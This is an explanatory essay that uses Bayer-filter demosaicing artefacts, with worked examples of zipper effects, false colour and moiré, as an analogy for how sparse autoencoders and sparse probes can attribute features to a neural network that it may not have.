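# Demosaicing artefacts as a model for how interpretability tools reconstruct a network from partial measurements

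## What a camera measures, what an interpretability tool measures, and what each must infer

Demosaicing is the step in a digital camera that produces a full-colour picture from a sensor that records only brightness. Each cell on the sensor counts photons through a tiny red, green or blue filter, so each pixel of the raw image holds a value for only one colour. Software then estimates the other two values from nearby pixels. Frédo Durand's textbook chapter *Demosaicking* treats this as one instance of a wider pattern, in which knowledge of what real images look like is used to fill in an incomplete measurement. The estimate is usually good, but at sharp edges and in fine textures it can fail and produce colours that were never in the scene.

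Interpretability researchers study what happens inside neural networks. They read long lists of numbers from a network and publish descriptions such as "this neuron detects French text". Their tools infer these descriptions from the numbers using built-in assumptions. Just as a demosaicing program can put colour into a grey scene, an interpretability tool might attribute a concept to a network that does not have it. One large difference is that a camera never records the colours that demosaicing fills in, whereas a researcher can read every number in a network exactly but lacks the right way to break those numbers into meaningful parts.

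### Measurements, null spaces and priors

Imaging engineers write their problem as y = Ax, where x is the full picture they want, stored as a long list of numbers, and y is the measurements. The forward model, A, turns a picture into measurements. Real measurements also contain noise, which *Analysis Plug-and-Play Methods for Imaging Inverse Problems* (2025) adds as a further term. For a camera with colour filters, *S3D-Mosaic* (2026), a paper on sensors that record many colour bands, writes A as a mask of zeros and ones that keeps one band at each pixel and drops the others. With three colours and 12 million pixels, y has 12 million entries and x has 36 million.

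Suppose x is a pair of unknown numbers and the only measurement is their sum, which is 10. The pair could be (7, 3), (5, 5) or (−90, 100), because adding an amount to one number and subtracting it from the other leaves the sum unchanged. These changes, all of the form (t, −t), make up the null space of the measurement matrix A, which is the set of vectors v for which Av = 0. *GSNR* (Gualdrón-Hurtado, Jacome and colleagues, 2026) explains that any x splits into a part that the measurements determine and a part that lies in the null space. If the true pair is (7, 3), the parts are (5, 5) and (2, −2). The sum determines (5, 5) but gives no information about (2, −2).

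To return a single answer, a method needs a prior, which is an assumption about which candidates are likely. If the prior is that the two numbers are nearly equal, the answer is (5, 5). If the prior is that only one of them differs from zero, (10, 0) and (0, 10) both remain possible, and the prior doesn't favour either. Both priors are wrong if the true pair is (7, 3), but checking the answers against the measurement would not reveal the mistake, because they all add up to exactly 10. Bhadra, Kelkar and colleagues (2020), in *On hallucinations in tomographic image reconstruction*, call anything in the null space "invisible" to the imaging system, and warn that an inaccurate prior can put false structures into a medical scan.

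Many reconstruction methods look for the x that makes the following quantity smallest:

½‖Ax − y‖² + η f(x)

The left-hand term grows when the candidate picture disagrees with the measurements. The function f expresses the prior as a number that is large for pictures the designer considers unlikely, such as those not made of smooth patches. The number η sets the prior's weight.

### Activations, features and superposition

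A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, each of which produces a vector of numbers called its activation. In the layers that matter here, each entry of the vector is the output of one neuron. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things in the input rather than to one recognisable property.

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) therefore look for features in directions of the activation space, which need not line up with single neurons. A feature is roughly a property of the input that the network represents, such as the presence of a dog's head or the name of a particular person. Elhage and colleagues found a satisfactory definition hard to write and deliberately avoided committing to one. If several features are present at once, the activation is the sum of their directions, each multiplied by the feature's strength. In *From superposition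 to sparse codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) illustrate this with an image network. They added its activation for a picture of an elephant to its activation for a picture of a pink ball, and the sum was close to its activation for a picture of both. Adding the raw pixels gave no significant match.

A space of m dimensions can hold at most m mutually perpendicular directions. Superposition is the hypothesis that a layer represents more than m features by letting their directions overlap. The formula y = Ax then applies again, where y is now the activation, x is the list of feature strengths, and the columns of A are the feature directions. Because x is longer than y, A has a null space. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) compares this to a solid object and its flat shadow.

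The smallest possible example comes from a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. Two features, each either on or off, share a single dimension in opposite directions, so that y = x₁ − x₂. A reading of 1 means that only x₁ is on, −1 means that only x₂ is on, and 0 means that both are off or both are on. If each feature is on with probability p, independently of the other, a decoder that always treats 0 as "both off" errs on a fraction p² of inputs and explains a share 1 − p/(1 − p) of each feature's variance. For features that are on 1% of the time, it makes one error in 10,000 inputs and explains about 99% of the variance. For features that are on 30% of the time, it explains only 57%. The best linear decoder explains 50% for any p.

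The decoder works because the features are rare, which is a fact about the inputs that cannot be determined from A. Its errors also follow a pattern that would lead anyone who trusted it to conclude that the two features never occur together, and that conclusion would come entirely from the decoder.

Compressed sensing is the mathematics of recovering a mostly-zero x from too few measurements, and its results are, in theory, encouraging for interpretability. Barin-Pacela and colleagues consider a case with a million possible concepts, of which 100 are active at once. A suitable nonlinear method needs about 920 dimensions to recover them, and a linear one needs about 20,000. A typical language-model layer has 4,096. But the figure of 920 assumes that the directions in A are suitably random and that whoever does the decoding already knows them.

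### The sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to do this decoding without knowing A. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs on a small language model, using 8 billion activations from a layer of 512 neurons. An SAE has two parts. The encoder turns an activation y into a longer list z:

z = ReLU(W(y − b) + c)

Here W is a matrix, b and c are vectors of constants, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Each entry of z is the strength of one latent, the SAE's candidate for a feature. The decoder then rebuilds the activation as a sum of directions:

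ŷ = Dz + b

The columns of D are the latents' directions, each of length 1. (Without that restriction, training could make z small and D large, and so escape the penalty that follows.) Training adjusts all of these numbers to minimise, on average over the activations,

‖y − ŷ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values in z. This is the imaging formula with different symbols: a term for disagreement with the measurement, plus a weighted prior. The prior here is sparsity, the assumption that only a few latents are needed for any one input. Some later designs drop the penalty and simply keep the k largest entries of z.

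Bricken and colleagues concentrated on an SAE with 4,096 latents. The null space of its decoder has at least 4,096 − 512 = 3,584 dimensions, which is seven eighths of the total, compared with two thirds for a three-colour camera. They acknowledge that recovering a long vector from a short one looks impossible, and is feasible only because the long vector is sparse. They also chose a fairly weak method, partly because a stronger solver might extract features from the activations that the network itself cannot read, a concern that camera engineers don't have.

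They do have the advantage of knowing A, though, because the manufacturer decided where each filter goes. *Demosaicking* notes that when software written for the standard filter layout processes raw data from a "quad" sensor, which groups filters of the same colour in blocks of four, the picture shows a regular pattern at the spacing of the blocks. An SAE has to learn the equivalent of the filter layout from the same data it decodes. Barin-Pacela and colleagues therefore separate two problems, finding the strengths when the directions are known and finding the directions themselves. Without further assumptions, the directions are not well defined, because for any invertible matrix M, replacing A with AM and x with M⁻¹x gives exactly the same activations.

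Sparsity narrows the choice but may not settle it. When directions overlap strongly, several sparse combinations can produce the same activation, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, argues that strong overlap is probably unavoidable in large language models. A low reconstruction error does not help to choose between these combinations, because they all reproduce the activation. *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) also points out that the training objective refers only to one layer's activations, with no term for how earlier layers produced them or what later layers do with them.

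The penalty is only part of an SAE's prior. The Kempner Institute's *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?* argues that the encoder's form imposes its own assumptions about how concepts are arranged in the data, and that an SAE works only to the extent that the concepts fit those assumptions. An SAE also trades accuracy for speed, because it encodes each activation in a single pass instead of searching for the best sparse code. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* proves that such an encoder cannot infer sparse codes accurately even in solvable cases. Only tests against known features can show how much this matters in practice.

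### Two ways to line up the camera and the network

The camera comparison fits interpretability in two places, one of which is sparse probing. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property of the input, such as whether a text is in French, from a network's activations. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) restricts the probe to at most k neurons. The neurons the probe reads correspond to the colour values a camera measures, and the other neurons correspond to the missing values.

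This mapping shows exactly which numbers went into the answer and which did not, but it is loose in three ways. The researcher could read the other neurons at any time, and leaves them out by choice to see whether a few are enough. Gurnee and colleagues select neurons for how well they predict the property in question, whereas a factory fixes a camera's filters before anyone takes a picture. A probe also does not estimate the values of the unread neurons. The inference that resembles demosaicing comes later, when someone infers from "these neurons predict French" how the whole layer represents French.

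For an SAE, the complete activation is the measurement, the longer list of feature strengths is the full picture, and sparsity is the prior. Researchers can record every neuron in an artificial network for as many inputs as they like, which Chris Olah's note *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* lists as an advantage over brain research. More recordings may help an SAE learn better directions, but they do not shrink the null space, because each new activation has its own unknown list of strengths.

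A camera directly measures a third of the colour values in a full-colour picture, and a demosaicing program can keep those and estimate the rest. But under superposition, every neuron's output can mix many features, so no feature's strength is measured by itself and an SAE must infer them all.

A deeper mismatch is that a network may not have a true list of features to recover. A scene does have a green value at a pixel with a red filter, and a camera with a prism and three sensors would have recorded it. Bricken and colleagues leave open whether networks are really composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact. The word "artefact" is therefore easier to justify where someone built in the features and knows what they are than in an ordinary language model.

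No published interpretability work appears to use demosaicing as a comparison. Researchers do use compressed sensing, which *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) says AI safety researchers "imported" from applied mathematics. Some imaging papers draw related comparisons. *Deep joint design of color filter arrays and demosaicing* models a camera as an autoencoder, with the filters as encoder and the software as decoder, and *Linear demosaicing inspired by the human visual system* (Alleysson, Süsstrunk and Hérault, 2005) draws an analogy between single-sensor cameras and human vision. Compressed sensing matches an SAE more closely, and its theorems give conditions under which recovery succeeds. Demosaicing is more useful for studying failure, because its errors are visible and engineers can trace them to particular assumptions.

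We can check the comparison case by case by asking five questions. The answers below are what we would expect if the mappings hold.

| Question | Camera | Sparse probe | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does the researcher or device measure? | One colour value per pixel | The outputs of k chosen neurons | The whole activation |
| What does the method infer? | The other two colours | Whether the layer represents a concept, and where | A list of latents, with their strengths and directions |
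| Which assumption fills the gap? | Nearby pixels, and the three colours, vary together | A few neurons carry the concept | Few latents are active at once |
| What would an artefact be? | A colour absent from the scene | A "French neuron" that really tracks something else | A latent that matches no feature of the network |
| How could anyone find it? | Compare the result with a full-colour original | Test other inputs, read more neurons, or switch the chosen ones off | Plant known features, or train again with a new seed |

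## Bayer demosaicing: how interpolation puts colour into a black-and-white scene

Most single-sensor cameras use the Bayer pattern, which the Kodak scientist Bryce Bayer patented in 1976 under the title *Color imaging array*. The pattern repeats a 2×2 tile with one red filter, one blue filter and two green filters on a diagonal. Cameras differ in which colour sits in the top-left corner. The examples below put red there and count rows and columns from 0:

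| | Column 0 | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 0 | R | G | R | G |
| Row 1 | G | B | G | B |

Half of the pixels measure green, a quarter measure red and a quarter measure blue. Software therefore has to estimate half of the green values and three quarters of the red and blue ones.

Bayer gave green the largest share because people see fine detail mainly in brightness, and green light contributes most to perceived brightness. The patent calls the green elements "luminance" elements and puts them at every other position, so that, unlike in earlier striped filters, they sample the scene equally densely along rows and columns. In an alternative layout, Bayer cut blue to one eighth of the sites because the eye resolves blue detail poorly. The filter layout therefore already depends on assumptions about human vision when the demosaicing software adds its own assumptions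 about the scene.

### Averaging the neighbours

The simplest demosaicing method, bilinear interpolation, treats the three colours as separate images and fills each gap with the average of the nearest measurements of the same colour. At a red or blue site the missing green value is

G = (G_up + G_down + G_left + G_right) / 4

Interpolation fills in a missing red value at a green site by averaging the two neighbouring red values, and at a blue site by averaging the four diagonal ones. Missing blue values are filled in the same way. This assumes that each colour changes smoothly from pixel to pixel, which is nearly true inside an evenly lit object, so the interpolated colours there are close to the true ones.

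The assumption that neighbouring pixels have similar green values is false at a sharp edge. Suppose a scene is black (0) up to column 1 and white (1) from column 2 on. In column 2, the green filters are in the odd rows and measure 1. At a red site in the same column, three of the four green neighbours are 1 and the left one is 0, so the estimate, which is their average, is 0.75. Green therefore alternates between 0.75 and 1 down column 2, and between 0 and 0.25 down column 1. Engineers call this alternating light and dark pattern along an edge the zipper effect.

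The edge also acquires a colour. Column 1 has no red filters, so its red value is halfway between the 0 of column 0 and the 1 of column 2. Column 2 has no blue filters, so its blue value is halfway between the 0 of column 1 and the 1 of column 3. The pixels beside the edge come out as follows, with values in the order red, green, blue:

| Pixel | True value | Bilinear result |
|---|---|---|
| Column 1, even rows | (0, 0, 0) | (0.5, 0, 0), dark red |
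| Column 1, odd rows | (0, 0, 0) | (0.5, 0.25, 0), brown |
| Column 2, even rows | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 0.75, 0.5), light orange |
| Column 2, odd rows | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 0.5), pale yellow |

If the edge moves one column to the right, red and blue change places and the fringe turns blue. The fringe's colour depends on where the edge falls on the sensor, which strongly suggests that it isn't part of the scene. Durand's *Demosaicking* attributes the fringe to the three colours crossing the edge at slightly different pixels. Better interpolation within each colour cannot remove it, because the error is in how the colours line up with each other.

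### Choosing a direction and interpolating colour differences

The zipper appears because the average mixes pixels from both sides of the edge. Edge-directed interpolation avoids this by comparing the green neighbours first and averaging only the pair that agrees better. In Durand's version,

G = (G_up + G_down) / 2 if |G_up − G_down| ≤ |G_left − G_right|

G = (G_left + G_right) / 2 otherwise

This rule assumes that scenes consist of smooth patches separated by edges, and that an edge runs in the direction where neighbouring pixels differ least. At a red site in column 2 of the example, the vertical difference is 0 and the horizontal difference is 1. The rule therefore averages the vertical pair and gets the correct value, 1, and the zipper disappears.

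A 2005 survey by Gunturk, Glotzbach and colleagues, also called *Demosaicking*, describes three variants. One compares green values, another compares the red (or blue) values two pixels away, and the method of Hamilton and Adams uses both. Hamilton and Adams also correct the average. For the horizontal direction at a red site, their estimate is

G = (G_left + G_right) / 2 + (2R − R_left − R_right) / 4

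where R is the red value measured at the site itself, and R_left and R_right are the red values two pixels to either side. If red rises to a peak at this pixel, the correction raises green as well. This can restore detail that plain averaging smooths away, provided that green really does peak where red does.

Red and blue still need a separate step, since their samples are sparser. Once every pixel has a green value, the software computes R − G at the red sites and B − G at the blue sites. It interpolates these differences bilinearly and then adds green back:

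R = G + (interpolated R − G)

B = G + (interpolated B − G)

This method assumes that colour varies more slowly across a picture than brightness does. At an edge between black and white, R − G is 0 on both sides. Interpolating a row of zeros is exact, so the orange fringe disappears.

Some methods use the ratio R/G instead, which models shading better. A red surface with the values (0.8, 0.2, 0.2) becomes (0.4, 0.1, 0.1) in half the light, so the ratio stays at 4 while the difference R − G falls from 0.6 to 0.3. But dividing by green is unreliable in dark areas, where green is small and noisy, and Durand considers the difference simpler and more robust in practice.

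Both versions go wrong where the colour itself changes. Suppose the red surface (0.8, 0.2, 0.2) is next to a grey one (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), and a grey pixel lies midway between two red sites, one on each surface. The interpolated difference is (0.6 + 0)/2 = 0.3, so the pixel's red value becomes 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8 and it comes out pink. This happens even if the green value is perfect, because the error comes from the same assumption that removes colour from black-and-white edges.

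### Two scenes with the same measurements

A single edge leaves enough evidence for the edge-directed rule to find the right direction, but very fine stripes may not. Suppose a scene is white in even columns and black in odd ones. All red sites are in even columns, so they read 1, and all blue sites are in odd columns, so they read 0. The green sites read 0 in even rows and 1 in odd rows.

Bilinear interpolation makes red 1 and blue 0 everywhere. At each red or blue site, two of the green neighbours are 1 and two are 0, so green is 0.5 and the pixel is (1, 0.5, 0), which is orange. The green sites keep their measured values of 0 or 1 and become red or yellow. Green averages 0.5 over the whole picture, so from a normal viewing distance the black and white stripes merge into flat orange. If the stripes shift by one pixel, every red site is 0 and every blue site is 1, and the picture turns blue.

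A scene with horizontal stripes of red and yellow would produce the same measurement at every sensor site. In this scene, red is 1 and blue is 0 everywhere, while green is 0 on even rows and 1 on odd rows. In the camera equation y = Ax, the difference between the two scenes lies in the null space of A.

Edge-directed interpolation cannot tell the scenes apart either. At a red site, the upper and lower green neighbours both read 1, and the left and right ones both read 0. Each pair agrees perfectly, so the two directions tie. The same happens at the blue sites, with the values exchanged. The result depends only on what the programmer chose to do about ties:

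| Choice in a tie | Green at red sites | Green at blue sites | Picture after the colour-difference step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical pair | 1 | 0 | Black and white vertical stripes |
| Horizontal pair | 0 | 1 | Red and yellow horizontal stripes |
| All four neighbours | 0.5 | 0.5 | Neither scene; orange on average |

With the vertical choice, R − G and B − G are 0 at every site where the software can compute them, so all three colours equal green and the software recovers the black-and-white scene exactly. With the horizontal choice, R − G is 1 and B − G is −1. Adding green back gives a red value of 2 in the odd rows and a blue value of −1 in the even rows. Clipping the values to the range from 0 to 1 then produces exactly the red-and-yellow scene.

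Software that rejected the horizontal choice because of those impossible values would be wrong whenever the camera really did face red and yellow stripes. Most people would guess that the stripes are black and white, because those are common and pixel-wide red and yellow stripes are not. That guess relies on a prior that no measurement in this example supports.

Durand's rule uses "≤", so it picks the vertical pair in a tie and gets the black-and-white scene right by luck. If the camera turns by 90 degrees, so that white falls on the even rows and black on the odd ones, the directions tie again and the same rule produces red and yellow vertical stripes. The three variants in Gunturk and colleagues' survey also tie on the original stripes, because all the red values are equal, as are all the blue values, so the variants' extra comparisons and corrections are 0. All three then average the four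 neighbours and produce orange.

In a real photograph, noise would break most ties, probably in different directions at neighbouring pixels. Durand mentions a "maze" or "labyrinth" of false colour that remains in striped shirts, tiled roofs and picket fences after edge-directed demosaicing.

Real stripes also seldom match the pixel grid exactly. If they repeat every 2.1 pixels instead of every 2, they drift against the grid by one pixel every 21 pixels. Bilinear interpolation then colours them in alternating orange and blue bands that repeat every 42 pixels. Photographers call such broad false patterns moiré. Demosaicing researchers often use a set of Kodak images that includes a photograph of a lighthouse with a white picket fence. This photograph is a standard test for moiré because the fence recedes into the distance, so its pickets become narrower on the sensor until they are too fine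 for the filter pattern.

### Brightness and colour at the same frequencies

Alleysson and colleagues explain these errors in terms of spatial frequency, which is how rapidly a pattern repeats across the picture. They write the three filter masks as cosines, and from these it follows that the raw image is

(R + 2G + B)/4 + (R − B)/4 · (cos πx + cos πy) + (R − 2G + B)/4 · cos πx · cos πy

where x is the column and y is the row. For whole numbers, cos πx is just +1 in even columns and −1 in odd ones. The first term is a weighted brightness, present at every pixel. The other terms are colour differences multiplied by the finest patterns that the sensor can record. Colour therefore occupies the highest frequencies of the raw image, and brightness is concentrated at the low ones.

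Demosaicing then means separating brightness from colour by frequency, which works as long as the two don't overlap. They overlap in the black and white stripes, whose brightness is 0.5 + 0.5 cos πx, because the difference between red and blue is also multiplied by cos πx in the formula. A method that assigns this frequency to colour treats the stripes as an excess of red and renders them orange. Shifting the stripes by one pixel reverses the sign and gives blue.

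The formula also explains why the alternative red-and-yellow scene needs stripes of its own. An even orange surface would add equal amounts of cos πx and cos πy to the raw image, whereas the black and white stripes add only cos πx. Horizontal stripes in the red-and-yellow scene's green channel cancel the extra cos πy.

Alleysson and colleagues derive four artefacts from this account, depending on how much of the frequency range a method assigns to brightness and how much to colour:

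| | Range too narrow | Range too wide |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | Blurring | A grid pattern in flat areas, where colour appears as fine brightness detail |
| Colour | "Watercolor" effect: colours spread past the edges of objects | False colour, where fine brightness detail appears as colour |

Classical methods mostly produce blurring and false colour, because they assign too narrow a range of frequencies to brightness and too wide a range to colour. Some newer methods produce the grid and watercolour effects instead. When brightness and colour overlap in the raw image, no choice of ranges avoids all four artefacts.

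Their own method extracts brightness with one fixed 11-by-11-pixel filter and treats what is left as colour. They scored it by peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), a measure in decibels that rises as the average squared error falls. On the lighthouse picture it reached 33.8 dB, compared with 25.4 dB for bilinear interpolation. The best competing method reached 35.3 dB but took about 14 times as long.

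From the same analysis, Alleysson and colleagues conclude that no other arrangement of three colours on a square grid keeps brightness and colour further apart in frequency. But when they doubled the red or blue sites instead of the green, PSNR rose on all four test images, by 0.2 to 0.9 dB. They argue that red and green usually resemble each other more than red and blue do, so the difference between red and green takes up less of the frequency range. The extra green filters suit the human eye, but on this evidence they don't make the reconstruction more accurate.

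### Measured errors and what an average can hide

To measure errors, researchers start with full-colour pictures, discard two of the three values at each pixel, run the demosaicing software and compare the result with the original. Gunturk and colleagues did this with 24 Kodak images. They measured colour error on a scale designed to match human perception, and counted the pixels with a zipper effect, meaning those that had come to differ noticeably from the neighbour they most resembled in the original. These are their averages for seven of the nine methods:

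| Method | Colour error | Pixels with zipper effect |
|---|---|---|
| Edge-directed | 2.12 | 24% |
| Constant colour ratio | 1.68 | 25% |
| Neighbours weighted by how likely an edge is | 2.05 | 7% |
| Hamilton and Adams | 1.41 | 21% |
| Fine detail copied from green to red and blue | 1.60 | 45% |
| Homogeneity-directed | 0.98 | 5% |
| Alternating projections | 0.97 | 6% |

Of the two best methods, homogeneity-directed demosaicing reconstructs the picture twice, interpolating once horizontally and once vertically, and at each pixel keeps the version with more uniform surroundings. The other, alternating projections, repeatedly adjusts the fine detail in red and blue to be closer to that in green, then restores the measured values.

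The measures sometimes rank the methods differently. Copying detail from the green channel gives a mid-range colour error but by far the most zippers. Alternating projections had the lowest average squared error, but the homogeneity-directed method produced fewer visible artefacts, including on the lighthouse fence. Gunturk and colleagues therefore recommend looking at the pictures as well as the scores.

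PSNR can hide false colour because it depends on the average error across a picture. For pixel values from 0 to 255, the usual range, it is 10 log₁₀(255² / mean squared error). If every value is wrong by 2.5 levels, the score is about 40 dB, and hardly anyone would notice the errors. The score is also about 40 dB if 99.9% of the values are perfect and the rest are wrong by 80 levels, but in a 12-megapixel picture those errors could fill a patch of 12,000 pixels with vivid false colour.

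Li, Gunturk and Zhang compared eleven methods in *Image Demosaicing*. Homogeneity-directed demosaicing had the lowest average PSNR on their Kodak images, at 39.4 dB, but was one of the four methods with the fewest artefacts on the lighthouse fence. The method with the third-highest PSNR was not among those four.

Scores also depend on the choice of pictures. Li and colleagues repeated the comparison on sections of high-quality IMAX film images, which they selected for strong and varied colours. Average scores fell from 39–42 dB to 31–35 dB. The largest fall, from 41.4 to 30.9 dB, means the average squared error became about eleven times as large. The method that came ninth on the Kodak images came first on the IMAX ones.

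Li and colleagues blame the assumption of constant colour differences, which holds less well in strongly coloured scenes. A lower score could also mean that the new pictures were harder for any method. But they tested one method that interpolates each colour separately, and it came second on the IMAX images. That supports their explanation, since a method that doesn't use the assumption should not suffer when it fails. The evidence would be stronger if they had also run this method on the Kodak images.

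The originals are a further weakness. Li and colleagues point out that most full-colour test pictures come from single-sensor cameras, so other software has already demosaiced them. A new method might then score well because it makes the same mistakes as that software. The Kodak images avoid this problem because they are scans of film photographs, but their quality is relatively low. A three-sensor camera would give a better reference.

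### Checks and remedies

Durand recommends that programmers first test their software on a uniform grey image. Every site reads the same value, so every average equals that value, every colour difference is 0, and the output should be the same grey. Any departure reveals a mistake in the program, such as reading the wrong neighbour. But bilinear interpolation passes this test even though it turns black and white stripes orange. A uniform image satisfies every assumption these methods make, so it cannot show what happens when one fails. Durand's other test image, a rectangle on a plain background, violates the smoothness assumption along its border, where zippers and colour fringes appear.

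Comparing a picture with the raw data would not help either, since most demosaicing methods leave the measured values unchanged. Gunturk and colleagues mention an exception, a method that chooses the most typical colour from the combinations in each 3×3 neighbourhood and may override the measurements. Its designers argue that this reduces false colour, even if it shifts some edges slightly.

Running several methods on the same raw data is more informative. Li and colleagues averaged the outputs of the three best methods on the Kodak images, and of two on the IMAX images, and PSNR improved noticeably both times. This suggests the methods' errors differed at least partly, since averaging identical errors would change nothing. Pixels where the methods disagree are therefore suspect. Agreement is weaker evidence that a pixel is right, because methods can share an assumption or a convention, as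 the three edge-directed variants do when they all turn the stripes orange.

A physical remedy is to change what the sensor measures. Many cameras have an optical low-pass filter, a thin layer in front of the sensor that spreads each point of light over neighbouring pixels. Suppose the filter averages the light evenly over 2×2 blocks. The black and white stripes then give 0.5 at every site, and any of the methods above returns a uniform grey. The red and yellow stripes give 1 at red sites, 0.5 at green sites and 0 at blue sites, and produce a uniform orange. The two scenes now give different measurements, and the average colour is right in both.

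But the blur also removes the stripes. Real filters blur less than this, but they still lose some sharpness to reduce colour errors. Alleysson and colleagues blurred a test picture enough for bilinear interpolation to reconstruct it without visible artefacts, and rejected the approach because it left only half of the frequency range that the sensor's pixels could have provided.

In an experiment that Gunturk and colleagues describe, people strongly preferred the demosaicing methods that gave the sharpest pictures, and no method stood out once the experimenters had equalised sharpness. According to Durand, manufacturers weakened or omitted the optical filter as demosaicing software improved. They now rely more on the software's assumptions, which in many products come from neural networks trained on example pictures.

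Demosaicing also leaves traces that investigators can find without the original image to compare against. After bilinear interpolation, half the green values, arranged in a checkerboard, are exact averages of their four neighbours. *Exposing digital forgeries in color filter array interpolated images* (Popescu and Farid, 2005) uses such regularities to detect tampering. Its algorithm alternates between estimating how likely it is that each pixel was interpolated and estimating which weighted average of neighbours best predicts the interpolated pixels. More elaborate demosaicing methods are harder to detect this way. *Image Forgery Localization via Fine-Grained Analysis of CFA Artifacts* (Ferrara, Bianchi and colleagues, 2012) looks for the same kind of trace region by region, on the assumption that an edited area has lost it.

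These traces show which values the software inferred, but not which of them are wrong. For example, a green value of 0.5 at a red site, the exact average of its neighbours, is wrong in the striped scene but would be correct on an evenly lit grey wall.

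## Sparse probing: inferring a concept from a few neurons

Researchers use sparse probing to find out whether a few of a layer's neurons are enough to predict a concept. Gurnee and colleagues developed the method for language models, whose layers can contain thousands of neurons. It has five steps:

1. Collect inputs and label them, for example as French or not French. Run the model on them and record the layer's neurons. A text consists of many tokens (the words and word fragments that a language model processes), so average each neuron's output over the text.
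2. Choose k neurons.
3. Fit a linear classifier to the outputs of those k neurons alone. The classifier multiplies each output by a weight, adds up the results and predicts "French" if the total is above a threshold.
4. Test the classifier on inputs that played no part in the earlier steps.
5. Repeat with other values of k to see how many neurons a good prediction needs.

The second step is difficult because a layer of 1,000 neurons contains about 8 trillion different sets of five. One shortcut is to rank the neurons by how much their average output differs between French text and other text, and take the top k. Another is to fit a classifier to many neurons, drop those with the smallest weights, and repeat until k are left. For small k, Gurnee and colleagues also used an exact algorithm that can prove that no other set of k neurons fits the training data better.

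They score each probe by its precision (the share of its positive predictions that are right) and its recall (the share of true cases it finds). The F1 score combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). A neuron with high recall and low precision may respond to something broader than the label, or to several unrelated things. A neuron with high precision and low recall may respond to something narrower, such as French nouns.

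### Single neurons and small groups

Gurnee and colleagues probed seven Pythia models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, for more than 100 features, including programming languages, parts of speech and facts about people. They found single neurons in the middle layers that were active almost only in French text, Go code or patent documents.

In the early layers, the neurons that responded to the phrase "social security" also responded to many unrelated phrases. But the unrelated phrases differed from neuron to neuron, so the sum of three such neurons separated "social security" almost perfectly from everything else the researchers checked. This is what superposition would look like in a real model. In larger models, concepts needed fewer neurons on average, although the number needed for parts of speech hardly changed.

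A probe that fails with one neuron and succeeds with several is not enough on its own to show superposition. For example, a network might represent "living female footballer" with three neurons, one each for living people, women and football. A probe for that concept would also score low at k = 1 and high at k = 3.

### A neuron for one concept that predicts another

Demosaicing can estimate red from green because the two usually vary together. Similarly, a probe for one concept can succeed by using a neuron for another concept that tends to occur in the same inputs.

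Suppose concept A is present in half of 1,000 inputs. Concept B is present in 90% of the inputs with A and in 10% of those without it. One neuron is on exactly when B is present, and a researcher trains a probe for A that reads only this neuron.

| | Neuron on (B present) | Neuron off (B absent) |
|---|---|---|
| A present | 450 inputs | 50 inputs |
| A absent | 50 inputs | 450 inputs |

The probe predicts A whenever the neuron is on, so it is right about 900 inputs and scores 90%. If the researcher then tests it on new inputs in which A and B are independent and a share q contain B, it is right about a share q of the inputs with A and 1 − q of those without. The average of these two accuracies is 50% for any q, the same as random guessing.

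A neuron that tracked A but was wrong on a random 10% of inputs would produce the same table. We can't tell the two kinds of neuron apart on the original inputs, just as we can't tell apart the two striped scenes that give a Bayer sensor the same readings. We can tell the neurons apart on the new inputs, where the unreliable A neuron would still score 90%.

A small k can make the mistake more likely. If the layer represents A through hundreds of neurons that each carry a little information about it, a one-neuron probe will select the B neuron, even if all the neurons together would identify A perfectly. Gurnee and colleagues argue that sparse probes are too simple to memorise patterns in the data. This is an advantage, but a probe needs only one neuron to exploit a correlated concept. In a likely example from their own work, a neuron that seemed to respond to hockey players turned out to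 look more like a neuron for Canada.

Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, measured how much of a probe's score can come from such correlations. They trained ordinary probes on an image network to detect 148 kinds of object, such as dogs and cars. For each kind, they then trained a second probe whose positive examples were 50 images that did not contain the object but that the first probe had misclassified as containing it. The second probes were trained without any examples of the object, yet they detected it with 74% accuracy on average, compared with 81% for the ordinary probes and 50% for guessing.

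This procedure makes the two probes somewhat similar, because the first selects the training images for the second. Even so, things that accompany or resemble the object were enough to produce about three quarters of the ordinary probe's advantage over guessing. These probes were not sparse, so reading more neurons does not by itself prevent the problem.

Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) varied the correlation in *From Isolation to Entanglement*. They generated sentences with known concepts and made some pairs, such as positive sentiment and science topics, occur together more or less often in the training data. The probes' ability to identify the concepts held steady up to a correlation of 0.5 and then declined. The correlation between A and B in the example above is 0.8. If two concepts always occur together, no method can separate them without further assumptions.

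### Checking what a probe responds to

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, were concerned that a probe might learn a task by itself instead of finding the answer in the network. They trained probes to identify parts of speech, using 45 possible tags. For a control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. Grammar is no help with these tags, so a probe has to memorise them word by word. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real tags minus the accuracy on the random ones:

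| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 points |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 points |

The two probes perform equally well on the real tags. But the neural network probe also learned most of the random tags, so its accuracy is much weaker evidence that the activations represent grammar.

This control would not reveal that the neuron encodes B rather than A. A probe that reads one on-or-off neuron cannot memorise random labels, so it would score about 50% on them, compared with 90% on A. Its selectivity would be 40 points, which would look excellent.

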